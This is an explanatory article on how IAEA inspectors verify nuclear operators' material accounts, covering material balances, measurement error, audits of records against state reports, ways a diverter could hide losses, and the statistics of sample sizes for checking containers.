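# How nuclear inspectors check operators' material accounts by sampling and independent measurement

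## What is declared, what is checked and how accounts can be falsified

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that civilian uranium and plutonium do not go into weapons. Much of the work is bookkeeping. A nuclear plant's operator measures the material that comes in, goes out and stays. The operator's government sends these figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors visit the plant to compare them with the material. Inspectors can seldom remeasure all of it, so they measure a random sample and use statistics to judge whether any differences look like measurement error or false accounts.

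The legal basis for these checks is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. States that join it without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, and each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for these agreements. It requires the state to keep a national system of accounts and the IAEA to verify that system's findings, partly through its own measurements. It also lists random sampling as a way to keep costs down.

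The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes three roles. The operator measures the material and keeps the records, a state or regional authority submits the reports and arranges access for inspectors, and the IAEA verifies both records and reports. All three are supposed to test whether the accounts balance within measurement error, but only the IAEA does so from outside the country being inspected.

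The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA reported that it covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

Inspectors need a declaration to check and access to the material it covers. After the June 2025 attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, Iran continued to admit inspectors to unaffected facilities. The IAEA's director general (2026) told the agency's Board of Governors in March that Iran had otherwise supplied neither the reports nor the access that its agreement requires. A later Board document (IAEA, 2026) noted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year. Sampling theory cannot help in that situation because inspectors have no material to sample.

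### The material balance

Inspectors check the accounts of one *material balance area* at a time. This is a plant, or part of one, for which the operator accounts for all nuclear material entering, leaving and present. The IAEA template requires the area's boundary to be drawn so that it is possible to determine the quantity in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock inside.

An *item* is one container or fuel assembly in the area. A *stratum* is a group of similar items whose contents the operator has established by the same method, and inspectors sample each stratum separately. Drums of clean uranium oxide powder might make up one stratum and drums of mixed scrap another, since scrap is much harder to measure well.

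The operator has two figures for the stock. The *book inventory* is what ought to be there: the result of the last stocktaking, plus every recorded increase since, minus every recorded decrease. The *physical inventory* is the sum of the measured or estimated amounts on hand on a given date. Subtracting the second from the first gives the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF. Written out in full,

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

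where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of the increases (mostly receipts), Y the sum of the decreases (shipments and measured losses) and PE the physical inventory at the end. All four terms are the operator's own figures.

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800. The book inventory is 700. If the operator finds 700 units on the premises, material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. If the operator finds 698, MUF is 2, and if the operator finds 703, MUF is −3, an apparent gain of material.

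What a MUF of 2 means depends on the kind of plant. At most reactors and fuel stores, the material stays in sealed or solid items that inspectors can count and identify. MUF there should be exactly zero, and any other value points to a problem, if only an accounting mistake. Plants that convert, enrich or reprocess material handle powders, liquids and gases, and the IAEA glossary treats a nonzero MUF at these plants as normal. Measurement error alone would produce one. The IAEA's manual of statistical methods (1982) lists further causes: unmeasured stock and waste streams, mistakes in recording or reporting, and theft or diversion (the removal of material from its declared peaceful use). MUF combines all of these, so the total alone does not show how much each contributed.

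### How much missing material matters

The agreements commit the IAEA to the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities". A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material from which making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The IAEA currently uses these values:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| High enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
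| Low enriched uranium (below 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The last two rows give the mass of that isotope alone, so for reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent, one significant quantity is 75 kg / 0.04 = 1,875 kg of uranium. The values allow for losses in conversion and manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses.

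These figures are used to plan inspections. A sampling plan is designed to detect a particular missing quantity, called the *goal amount* M. Under the IAEA's inspection criteria, the goal amount for a facility is one significant quantity over the period between two stocktakings. How often inspectors should look depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into finished weapon components. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days starting from plutonium metal, one to three months from plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low enriched uranium.

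### Measurement error and the two ways a test can fail

Inspectors trying to find 8 kg in a plant that handles hundreds of kilograms have to know how inaccurate the measurements are likely to be. The IAEA manual distinguishes *errors* from *mistakes*. An error is the difference between a measured value and the true one, and every measurement has some error. A mistake is a recorded value that differs from the measured one, for example because a clerk swapped two digits. Errors have a probability distribution that statisticians can estimate, but mistakes generally do not.

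Measurement error comes in two main kinds. When someone weighs cans of uranium oxide powder, each reading is off by a slightly different amount, depending on how the can sits on the scale and on the room's temperature and humidity. This is *random error*. The scale may also have a *systematic error*, which is the same for every can, no matter who weighs it. In the manual's example, the scale always reads 3 grams too high.

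If the random error has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 2 grams and the operator weighs a can of exactly 10,000 grams a hundred times, high readings offset low ones, and the standard deviation of the average falls to 2/√100 = 0.2 grams. But the average settles near 10,003 grams because every reading includes the 3-gram systematic error, and a thousand more weighings would not remove it. The gap between the two kinds of error grows over a whole stock. If the operator weighs 1,000 cans once each, the random errors in the total have a standard deviation of 2 × √1,000, or about 63 grams, while the systematic error is 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 grams.

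Systematic error in a scale can be reduced by weighing an object of known mass and correcting the scale. Calibration is itself a measurement, so some unknown bias remains. Other errors are intermediate, staying constant for a week or within one laboratory and then changing. According to the manual, systematic error is the dominant kind in many safeguards applications and is the factor that limits what accounting can detect.

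Inspectors can use an estimate of the combined error to set a threshold and raise an alarm when MUF exceeds it. The *false alarm probability*, alpha, is the chance that this test signals missing material when none is missing. The *non-detection probability*, beta, is the chance that the checks fail to reveal a stated diversion that has taken place. The *detection probability* is one minus beta. The IAEA generally keeps alpha small, at around 1 percent, because each alarm sets off an investigation.

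A smaller alpha, the probability of a false alarm, also lowers the chance of detecting a real loss. For plants that reprocess plutonium, the IAEA glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 percent (one standard deviation) in closing a material balance, a value that comes from operating experience in the 1970s. For a small plant with a balance covering 200 kg of plutonium, that is 2 kg. If the threshold is three standard deviations, or 6 kg, and errors are normally distributed, a false alarm would occur about once in 740 balances if no plutonium has been removed. If somebody removes 8 kg, the expected material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kg, and the calculated MUF has an 84 percent chance of exceeding the threshold.

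If the plant instead handles 800 kg, the standard deviation is 8 kg and the threshold is 24 kg. The same removal then has only about a 2 percent chance of setting off the alarm. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations raises that chance to only 16 percent and makes false alarms about seventeen times as frequent. The removal is hard to detect even though nobody has falsified the accounts, because the plant handles so much material that measurement error can hide the loss.

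When inspectors check a sample of items, they can detect a shortfall only if the sample includes at least one item with material missing and the measurement is good enough to show it. They can therefore fail by measuring many items too crudely or by measuring too few items, however precisely.

### Ways to hide a removal

A diverter can hide a loss within the measurement error of honest accounts, falsify the accounts, or do both. The IAEA manual works through the possibilities using the balance above and ignoring measurement error. In every row after the first, 100 units are missing and the true closing stock is 600. The entries show the figures in the operator's books.

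| What happens | Opening | Receipts | Shipments | Closing | MUF | Hidden by false entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal, honest books | 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 600 | 100 | 0 |
| Removal, closing stock overstated | 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 700 | 0 | 100 |
| Removal, shipments and closing stock both overstated | 1,000 | 500 | 820 | 630 | 50 | 50 |
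| Removal, opening stock understated | 900 | 500 | 800 | 600 | 0 | 100 |

The second row is *diversion into MUF*. The diverter removes material without falsifying the accounts, so the loss appears as MUF. The diverter hopes that measurement uncertainty will hide it, which would be a reasonable hope at the 800 kg plant.

The third row is *diversion into D*, in which the material is gone but the records still list it as present. MUF is zero, so no calculation from the operator's figures can reveal the loss. Inspectors can detect it only by remeasuring the containers. The name comes from the D statistic, which inspectors compute from the differences between the operator's values and their own.

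The fourth row mixes the two methods. In the fifth, the operator understates the opening stock and later removes the surplus, which never appeared in the books. The manual adds that an operator who fears inspectors will notice the low opening figure can understate the closing stock too, at 560 instead of 600. MUF is then 40, with 60 units hidden, and if the discrepancies are discovered, the operator can blame a systematic error that makes the measuring system always read low.

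Material can also go missing between two areas. If the shipper's figure for a drum of uranium oxide is 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, the *shipper/receiver difference* is 5 kg. In *diversion into shipper/receiver differences*, somebody takes material from the transfer and passes the gap off as a difference between two sets of instruments, which rarely give exactly the same reading. As with diversion into MUF, the test compares the difference with its expected uncertainty.

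If nobody verifies discards, transfers to waste and similar changes, an operator can adjust them to bring material unaccounted for (MUF) to a desired value. The IAEA glossary calls these entries "MUF tuners". Waste is well suited to this because the expected uncertainty in closing a material balance is 25 percent for a separate waste store, compared with 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication. A state may also deceive inspectors by borrowing material from another facility until they leave, replacing fuel assemblies with dummies, or tampering with the IAEA's seals and cameras.

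Falsifying the contents of items creates *defects*, which are items whose declared content differs from the inspector's finding by more than measurement error explains. In a *gross defect*, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a *partial defect*, some fraction of it remains. In a *bias defect*, only a small fraction is missing.

The three sizes present different problems for inspectors. A diverter who wants 8 kg of plutonium from a store of cans holding 2 kg each could empty four of them. A simple instrument could tell an empty can from a full one, but the inspector would have to pick at least one of those four. If the diverter took half the contents of eight cans instead, there would be twice as many targets, but the inspector would need a better instrument. The diverter could also take 20 grams, or 1 percent, from each of 400 cans. Almost any sample would then include some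 of them, yet a measurement with an error of 1 percent or more could not reliably show that any single can was short.

### Why inspectors assume that a misstatement may be deliberate

For planning purposes, the IAEA manual treats every misstatement in a plant's accounts as an intentional attempt to mask diversion. Most wrong figures could be innocent, and the manual acknowledges that operators make mistakes in recording data. Its reason is that an inspection has to be effective and credible against every possible combination of overstatements and understatements, including the worst one, which a competent diverter would choose.

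Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a diverter can study the inspection routine and choose the stratum, the size of the defects and the direction of the false entries to exploit its gaps. If inspectors planned only for overstated closing stocks, they would miss the falsification in the fifth row of the table. If they carried only simple instruments, they would miss the 400 shaved cans. If they concentrated on places where honest mistakes are common, a diverter who knew this would remove material elsewhere. The manual therefore considers game theory, the mathematics of contests in which each side chooses its moves with the other's in mind. It reports that plans derived this way agree closely with those from other methods that also assume an adversary.

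The assumption determines how many items inspectors check and how well they measure them, but it does not establish guilt. If an inspector finds a can 20 grams short, the cause could equally be a bad calibration, a copying mistake or theft, and the inspector has to find out which.

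## Auditing the operator's records against the state's reports

Before measuring anything, inspectors audit the paperwork to establish what material the operator claims to have and whether the state has reported the same figures to the IAEA. The IAEA glossary calls this step the examination of records. It is meant to produce a correct set of figures against which to check the material. The audit is good at finding mistakes and careless falsifications, but a diverter who has altered every document consistently can pass it.

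The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares the arrangement to the auditing of a bank, with the state's own safeguards inspectors as internal auditors and the IAEA as the external auditor.

### Records and reports

Under the IAEA template for safeguards agreements, the state must arrange for two sets of records to be kept for each material balance area and retained for at least five years. *Accounting records* show how much material of each type is present and every change in that amount. *Operating records* show how the plant ran, including the calibration of tanks and instruments, the steps staff followed in a stocktaking, and what they did to find the cause and size of any accidental loss.

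The figures in accounting records come from *source documents*, such as weighing tickets, laboratory results and delivery receipts signed by the shipper and the receiver. Operators keep their accounts by the *batch*, a portion of material described by a single set of measurements. A batch can be one large cylinder or twenty similar drums. States write these record-keeping duties into national law. In the United States, for example, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule requires operators to record the source data for each batch, with plutonium and enriched uranium in grams and other uranium in kilograms.

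The state then sends the IAEA three kinds of report, all of which the template requires:

| Report | Contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory change report | Every increase and decrease, batch by batch | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred or was established |
| Physical inventory listing | Every batch on hand at the stocktaking | Attached to the material balance report |
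| Material balance report | Opening stock, total changes, book inventory, closing stock and MUF | 30 days after the stocktaking |

A technical annex to each agreement, known as Code 10, sets the format of the state's reports. Under the model *Subsidiary Arrangement*, the state numbers the reports for each area consecutively, so a gap in the numbers reveals a missing report. Twice a year the IAEA sends the state a statement of the book inventory it has calculated from these reports. According to the IAEA glossary, the statement does not imply that anyone has verified the data.

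### One cylinder from weighing ticket to IAEA database

Enrichment plants ship uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and travels in steel cylinders. Suppose a plant in one country sells a cylinder of it to a fuel factory in another. The cylinder weighs 2,885 kg full and 635 kg empty, so it holds 2,250 kg of hexafluoride. Uranium makes up 67.6 percent of the compound by weight, which gives 1,521 kg of uranium. The laboratory finds an enrichment of 4 percent, or 60.84 kg of uranium-235. The two weighings, the conversion factor and the laboratory result are the source data for this batch.

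The exporting state must tell the IAEA about the shipment in advance if it exceeds one *effective kilogram*, a unit that counts more highly enriched uranium more heavily. For this material, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the shipment counts as 1,521 × 0.04² = 2.4. The notice should normally arrive at least two weeks before the plant prepares the cylinder for shipping, so that inspectors can measure and seal it before it leaves.

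When the cylinder leaves the enrichment plant on 14 March, staff record the shipment in a journal and then in the ledger, the running account that gives the book inventory. The IAEA handbook recommends that every ledger entry refer back to a journal, a change document or a source record. An auditor can then trace the figure of 1,521 kg to the two weighings behind it.

The fuel factory receives the cylinder on 20 March. It reports the receipt at the shipper's figure, 1,521,000 grams, regardless of its own measurement. The export and import both take place in March, so the two states must report them by 30 April. On 3 April the factory weighs the cylinder at 2,883 kg, 2 kg less than the shipper did. The same calculation gives a uranium content of 1,519,648 grams. The factory enters a shipper/receiver difference of 1,352 grams, dated 3 April, and the importing state includes it in the April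 report, due by 30 May.

At its headquarters, the IAEA pairs the exporter's entry with the importer's, a process called *transit matching*. Twice a year it sends states the results and asks about unmatched entries. A shipment may lack a matching receipt because a report was late, a batch number was mistyped, or the cylinder never arrived.

The factory books the receipt at the shipper's weight, so matching entries show that the two sides agree on the shipper's figure, but not that the figure is right. The receiver's own weighing and analysis provide the evidence about the contents, and their results appear in the shipper/receiver difference. A match is stronger evidence when the plants are in different countries, because both countries would have to cooperate to produce a false pair of entries. If both plants are in the same country, one authority submits both entries and could make them agree.

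Each entry also carries a code showing where its figures came from. A plant uses one code for batches it has measured itself and others for figures based on measurements made elsewhere or earlier. However, under the IAEA glossary, a plant may report a batch as "measured" if it has measured only some of the quantities and accepted the rest from the shipper. The fuel factory in the example weighed the cylinder but did not analyse the uranium. Its entry would carry the code for "measured" even though nobody there had checked the enrichment or the 60.84 kg of uranium-235 calculated from it. An auditor would have to look at the source documents to notice this.

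### What inspectors check in full and what they sample

The 1982 IAEA manual lists the record checks in order and adds a count of the items. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Check | Extent | A mistake it would find |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the strata and recalculate MUF | Everything | The operator left one stratum out of the closing stock |
| Compare receipts, shipments and inventories in the records with the state's reports | Everything | The ledger shows 1,521 kg and the report 1,251 kg |
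| Recalculate individual entries from their source data | Normally a sample | A clerk subtracted the wrong empty weight |
| Count the items | Everything or a sample | The list shows 40 cylinders and the store holds 39 |

Inspectors can check all the totals and reports because there are relatively few of them and checking them requires only the documents. Tracing an entry to its source takes longer because someone has to find the ticket and the laboratory result and redo the calculation, and a large plant has thousands of entries.

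The sampled check finds mistakes that the full checks cannot. If the clerk used 535 kg instead of 635 kg as the cylinder's empty weight, the ledger would show 67.6 kg too much uranium. The stratum total would still add up, and the state's report would still match the ledger, because everyone after the clerk copied and added the wrong number correctly. An inspector would find the error only by going back to the weighing ticket.

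The IAEA manual suggests combining the sampled checks. An inspector picks items at random from the operator's list, finds them in the store, recalculates their declared contents from the source data and then makes a quick measurement. This links each figure to a particular container as well as to a paper record.

The IAEA handbook advises state inspectors to follow entries from the records to the source and from the source to the records. An auditor who samples from the ledger can discover that an entry has no weighing ticket or disagrees with it. But if a cylinder arrived and nobody entered it, no sample from the ledger will include it. To find that omission, the auditor has to start with the delivery receipts or the weighing station's log and look for the corresponding entries.

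Some small differences are harmless because a state may report rounded figures. If a plant receives three batches of natural uranium of 10.4 kg each, the inventory change report can show three entries of 10 kg, totaling 30 kg, while the ledger total of 31.2 kg becomes 31 kg in the material balance report. The state explains the 1 kg difference with a *rounding adjustment*, which an auditor can recalculate exactly.

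When the checks are complete, the inspector updates the book inventory from the last inspection using the records since then. A *discrepancy*, as the IAEA uses the term, is any inconsistency within the records, between records and reports, or between either of these and what inspectors observe. Most of the mistakes in the table would be simple to correct. But if nobody can explain a discrepancy, the IAEA may conclude that declared material is missing.

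### Getting the operator's figures before the inspectors arrive

States can now submit their accounting reports through the State Declarations Portal, a secure website that the IAEA also uses to reply. The portal makes reports easier to send and compare, but the reporting deadlines still allow a long delay. If a fuel factory receives a cylinder on 1 March, the state has until 30 April to report it. By then the factory may have turned the uranium into fuel pellets, so inspectors could no longer weigh the cylinder as it arrived. An operator who can delay committing to its figures could also wait to see which items inspectors measure, then adjust its figures for the others.

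*Mailbox declarations* address both problems. The operator sends agreed information to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time. A fuel factory, for example, might declare its receipts, material in process, finished product and shipments every day. The declarations give inspectors a dated record of what the operator claimed before it knew whether they would inspect. According to the IAEA glossary, these declarations do not replace the state's reports.

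Inspectors then arrive on randomly chosen days with little warning, which the IAEA calls a *short notice random inspection*. The template normally requires at least 24 hours' notice for plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week for most others. It also lets the IAEA carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

Suppose inspectors visit a fuel factory on five random days out of 250 working days, and each cylinder stays in the store for ten working days before the operator empties it. A particular cylinder then has about a 19 percent chance of being there during at least one visit. If inspectors instead did a single stocktaking on a date known in advance, the operator could make sure that no falsified cylinder was present. With random visits, if the operator falsified 20 cylinders that passed through the store one after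 another, at least one would almost certainly be there during a visit, though inspectors would still have to choose it for measurement.

According to the glossary, the approach covers 100 percent of domestic transfers of material at fuel factories. This probably means that every transfer could be checked, since five visits a year would not allow inspectors to measure them all. The inspections also make it harder for plants to lend each other material, because neither plant knows when it will need the material back. At fuel factories, they can replace the simultaneous inspections of several plants that the IAEA otherwise uses to catch such borrowing.

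### Entries that can be used to adjust MUF

Several legitimate kinds of entry can serve as "MUF tuners", and auditors have to test each kind differently.

The small plutonium plant from the previous section has a balance covering 200 kg and an alarm threshold of 6 kg. If somebody removes 8 kg, MUF is also 8 kg, ignoring measurement error. But if the plant sends 4 kg of plutonium to waste during the same period and the operator records 6.5 kg, MUF falls to 5.5 kg and the alarm does not go off. If the waste measurements have an uncertainty of 25 percent, one standard deviation of the declared amount is about 1.6 kg. Even if inspectors remeasured the waste and found exactly 4 kg, the result would be only about one and a half standard deviations below the declared value, a difference that measurement error could easily explain.

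How an auditor can test the waste figure depends on what happened to the waste. A *measured discard* is material that the operator has measured, or estimated from measurements, and disposed of in a way that makes it unfit for further nuclear use. Any independent measurement has to take place before disposal, because only the records remain afterwards. *Retained waste* is material that the operator considers unrecoverable for the time being and stores at the plant. It leaves the area's inventory, so it doesn't appear in the next stocktaking, but it remains under safeguards and can still be measured. The operator can later transfer retained waste back into the inventory, so auditors should compare transfers in both directions over several periods.

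The IAEA handbook recommends that state inspectors check that discards, accidental losses and transfers to waste are credible and stay within limits set beforehand. It also recommends tracking trends in these figures and in cumulative MUF, the sum of MUF over several periods. In the plutonium plant, an auditor might notice that waste had risen from 2 percent of the material to more than 3 percent while the process stayed the same. Tracking trends would also show the combined size of several small accidental losses, each just below the level at which the state must send the IAEA a special report.

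*Nuclear loss* is easier to check because physics limits how large it can be. The entry covers material that turns into other elements or isotopes, either in a reactor or by radioactive decay in storage. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years. If a store holds 100 kg of plutonium and a tenth of it is plutonium-241, just under half a kilogram will decay in a year. An operator who records a loss of 2 kg has removed about 1.5 kg too much from the books, and an auditor who knows the isotopic composition can calculate the error.

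Operators can also have good reasons to correct entries later, such as a typing mistake or a better analysis of a batch. A correction has to identify the entry it changes, the state can attach a short note explaining the reason, and the IAEA's information system keeps a history of all changes. An auditor should look for corrections that reduce MUF after a stocktaking. If the operator lowers an earlier receipt by 3 kg because of a new laboratory result, the auditor can ask for that result. The auditor can also check whether the operator applied the same correction to other batches measured by the same method, since a real calibration problem would affect them too.

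The closing stock can also contain an adjustable figure. Some material, known as *hold-up*, sticks to the inside of pipes and equipment. The operator has to include it in the physical inventory but usually estimates it with a model of the equipment. The IAEA glossary says that these estimates are less certain than ordinary accounting measurements. An operator who raises the estimate increases the closing stock and lowers MUF. Auditors can compare the estimate with the amounts recovered when staff cleaned the equipment or changed its filters. The glossary advises minimising hold-up before a stocktaking, which leaves less to estimate.

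### Why consistent books can still be false

Every record check described so far compares one document with another. If someone falsifies the first document in the chain and everyone else copies it correctly, the documents will still agree.

Suppose the fuel factory makes 1,490 kg of the uranium in each cylinder into pellets and sends the other 31 kg to waste. The operator diverts 30 kg from each cylinder, leaving 1,460 kg for pellets, and writes 61 kg on the weighing tickets for waste. The ledger, the inventory change report and the material balance report all show 61 kg. Recorded pellets and waste add up to the 1,521 kg received, so MUF is zero. If the operator has done this since the factory opened, the waste figures show no sudden change either. At this rate the operator needs 63 cylinders to obtain a significant quantity of uranium at 4 percent enrichment.

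The IAEA handbook acknowledges this weakness in its comparison with a bank. Accounts will reveal every loss, however it happened, if nobody has tampered with the accounting system. Safeguards inspectors cannot assume that an operator or a state has not done so.

Operating records help because they describe the same activity in other ways. After 63 cylinders, the factory has sent 1,953 kg of uranium to waste but declared 3,843 kg. If its drums hold about 5 kg each, the waste station's log should show roughly 390 drums, while the declared amount would need almost 770. The operator could invent the extra drums, but a count would show that they do not exist. Or the operator could keep the true number of drums and declare nearly 10 kg in each. The books would then be consistent, but the declared contents would be false, and inspectors can measure the drums.

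The materials that a process consumes provide a similar check. A factory that recovers uranium from scrap dissolves the scrap in acid, so its acid use should rise and fall with the amount of scrap it claims to have processed. A large batch of recovered scrap with no matching use of acid would need an explanation. Staff can use more acid than necessary or reuse some of it, so this check would miss small diversions.

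At a reactor, operating records are part of the accounting because operators calculate the plutonium formed in the fuel from the reactor's heat output rather than weighing it. The records must show that output and the location of each fuel assembly. As a rough rule, a reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about 1 gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so one that runs at 25 megawatts for 300 days makes about 7.5 kg, nearly a significant quantity. If the operator declares only 200 days, about 2.5 kg never enters the accounts, and MUF cannot show the loss of material that was never recorded. An auditor might find the missing days by comparing the power log with fuel movements or cooling records. The IAEA used old operating records extensively to reconstruct South Africa's past production of enriched uranium.

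The operator also writes the operating records, and a determined diverter can falsify them. But each additional record has to agree with the others, and some can be checked against records held elsewhere, such as an acid supplier's invoices or a grid company's figures for the electricity a power station delivered. The diverter's safest choice is a false figure that only a measurement could contradict, such as 10 kg on the label of a waste drum that contains 5 kg of nuclear material.

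## Choosing how many items to check

Inspectors have to check a drum itself to find out whether its label is false, but a large plant has too many drums and cans to check them all. So they check a random sample, which has to be large enough that, if someone has falsified the contents of some items, it will probably include at least one of them.

The quickest checks are *attribute tests*, which give a yes-or-no result for each item. An inspector might tip a container to feel whether it is roughly its recorded weight, or use a radiation detector to confirm that it holds uranium of about the right enrichment. These tests can find gross defects, such as emptied containers, but finding partial and bias defects requires better instruments and additional samples.

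### Two example plants

The IAEA (1982) manual of statistical methods works out its sampling plans for two simplified plants.

The uranium fuel plant makes pellets from low enriched uranium. During a balance period it receives 12,000 containers of uranium oxide powder, each holding 20 kg of uranium, and ships 47,760 containers of pellets, each holding 5 kg. It also has solid waste, scrap and sludge from grinding the pellets. The goal amount M is 1,500 kg of uranium. At 5 percent enrichment, that much uranium would contain 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity.

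The mixed oxide plant makes fuel from a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides. It receives 768 containers of plutonium oxide in a year, each containing 2 kg of plutonium, and turns most of the material into pellets. At the closing stocktaking it has 360 containers of mixed oxide powder, which contain an average of 0.375 kg of plutonium each. Here M is 8 kg of plutonium.

In both plants the inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of M, so the non-detection probability beta is 0.05.

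### The chance of missing every falsified item

A diverter who faces only attribute tests does best to empty each falsified item completely, because that keeps the number of falsified items as low as possible. That number, r, is M/x rounded up, where M is the goal amount and x is the average content of an item. For the mixed oxide powder, 8 kg divided by 0.375 kg is 21.3, so the diverter has to empty 22 containers.

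The inspectors follow a *zero-defect rule*, which means they count even one defect in the sample as a detection. The IAEA manual adopts this rule because it requires the fewest checks. If inspectors counted only two or more defects in the mixed oxide powder as a detection, they would need to check 70 containers instead of 45 to have the same 95 percent chance of one.

Detection in this sense only starts an investigation, as Stewart and Schneider explained in an early paper, *Verification Sampling Techniques in a Safeguards Situation*. According to the IAEA manual, inspectors who find a defect generally cannot check the whole stratum, but should estimate how the defect affects material unaccounted for (MUF). They can also draw a further sample, for which the IAEA glossary provides a *follow-up* sampling plan.

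The chance of missing every falsified item is easiest to see in a small store. Suppose it has 40 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and a diverter has emptied four. An inspector picks 10 cans at random and leaves 30 unchecked. The chance that the first empty can is among those 30 is 30/40. If it is, 29 of the other 39 cans are also unchecked, so the chance that the second empty can is one of them is 29/39. Continuing in this way, the chance that the inspector misses all four is

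30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 = 0.30

The inspector has a 70 percent chance of finding the diversion after checking a quarter of the cans. For a stratum of N items, of which r are falsified and n are in the sample, the same reasoning gives

P(miss all) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − r + 1)/(N − r + 1)

The underlying distribution is *hypergeometric*, which applies whenever someone draws items from a finite collection without putting them back. If the inspector checks more than N − r items, the product is zero, because there are not enough good items to fill the sample. In the small store, this happens once the inspector checks 37 cans.

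### The sample size formula

The product is awkward to solve for n, so the IAEA uses an approximation. It replaces every fraction with the first one, (N − n)/N, which turns the product into (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to beta and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = N(1 − beta^(1/r)), rounded up

In the small store, the approximation gives a 0.75⁴ = 0.32 chance of missing all four cans, slightly more than the exact 0.30. The approximation never understates the chance of a miss, because each later fraction in the exact product is smaller than the first. Inspectors who use the formula therefore check slightly more items than they need to.

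For the powder in the uranium fuel plant, r = 1,500/20 = 75, and

n = 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) = 469.9

The inspectors check 470 containers, about 4 percent of the total. For the mixed oxide powder, the IAEA manual uses M/x without rounding, which gives a sample of 48. The formula in the IAEA glossary rounds M/x up to 22, which lowers the sample to 46.

Each plutonium oxide container holds 2 kg, so a diverter needs to empty only four, and the formula requires inspectors to check 405 of the 768. They have to check more than half of this stratum but only one in eight of the mixed oxide containers, because a sample of a given size is much more likely to miss all four falsified items than all 22.

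When M is many times larger than the content of one item, a 95 percent chance of detection takes about 3 × Nx/M checks, or three for every goal amount in the stratum. The 240,000 kg of uranium powder is 160 goal amounts, so this rule gives 480 checks. The number of containers hardly matters, because if the same powder were split among twice as many, the diverter would have to empty twice as many to get the same amount. For 24,000 containers of 10 kg, the full formula would give 475 checks instead of 470.

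The approximation costs inspectors very little extra work. The IAEA manual also gives a more accurate formula,

n = ½(1 − beta^(1/r))(2N − r + 1)

which lowers the sample from 470 to 469 for the uranium powder and from 46 to 45 for the mixed oxide powder. Two IAEA statisticians later compared the standard formula with the exact calculation. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that in every case relevant to safeguards the exact sample was either the same size or at most three items smaller. They considered the exact method appealing where samples are expensive. Three fewer items would make little difference to an inspector tipping drums, but they could matter if each one meant a laboratory analysis of plutonium.

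### How high a detection probability to aim for

The manual's examples use a detection probability of 95 percent. The IAEA glossary now lists three common *verification levels*, called random low, medium and high, with detection probabilities (1 − beta) of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The table gives the sample sizes for three strata at these levels.

| Detection probability | Mixed oxide powder (N = 360, r = 22) | Plutonium oxide (N = 768, r = 4) | Uranium oxide powder (N = 12,000, r = 75) |
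|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (low) | 4 | 42 | 36 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 12 | 123 | 111 |
| 0.9 (high) | 36 | 337 | 363 |
| 0.95 (1982 examples) | 46 | 405 | 470 |

The first few checks raise the chance of detection the most. In the mixed oxide powder, 12 checks give the inspectors a 50 percent chance of finding the diversion. Roughly every 11 checks after that halve the chance of missing it, so going from 90 to 95 percent takes almost as many checks as reaching the first 50 percent.

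A detection probability of 20 percent can be useful when inspections are repeated. The diverter has a four-in-five chance of escaping one inspection, but if the falsified containers are still there at the next four inspections, and the inspectors draw a new sample each time, the chance of escaping all five falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. This only helps if the IAEA can accept late detection. Plutonium that a state could turn into weapon components within weeks may be gone long before the fifth inspection.

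The levels also describe only the chance of picking a falsified item, which the IAEA glossary calls the *selection probability*. The chance that the instrument then recognises the defect is the *identification probability*. If the test cannot always tell an empty container from a full one, inspectors achieve less than the stated level. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, who developed a method for combining several instruments, also started from the IAEA formula and then increased the sample to allow for defects that the instrument misses.

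### Dividing the checks among strata

In the calculations so far, the diverter takes the whole goal amount from one stratum. A diverter could instead take a little from several strata and falsify fewer items in each. The IAEA manual examines this possibility for the uranium fuel plant. For each stratum, the table shows the sample size from the formula with beta at 0.05 and the result of a game-theory calculation explained below.

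| Stratum | Items | Uranium per item (kg) | Sample from the formula | Sample from game theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide powder received | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 479 |
| Pellets shipped | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 477 |
| Solid waste | 2,770 | 0.4332 | 3 | 3 |
| Scrap, opening stock | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Sludge, opening stock | 800 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Scrap, closing stock | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Sludge, closing stock | 800 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
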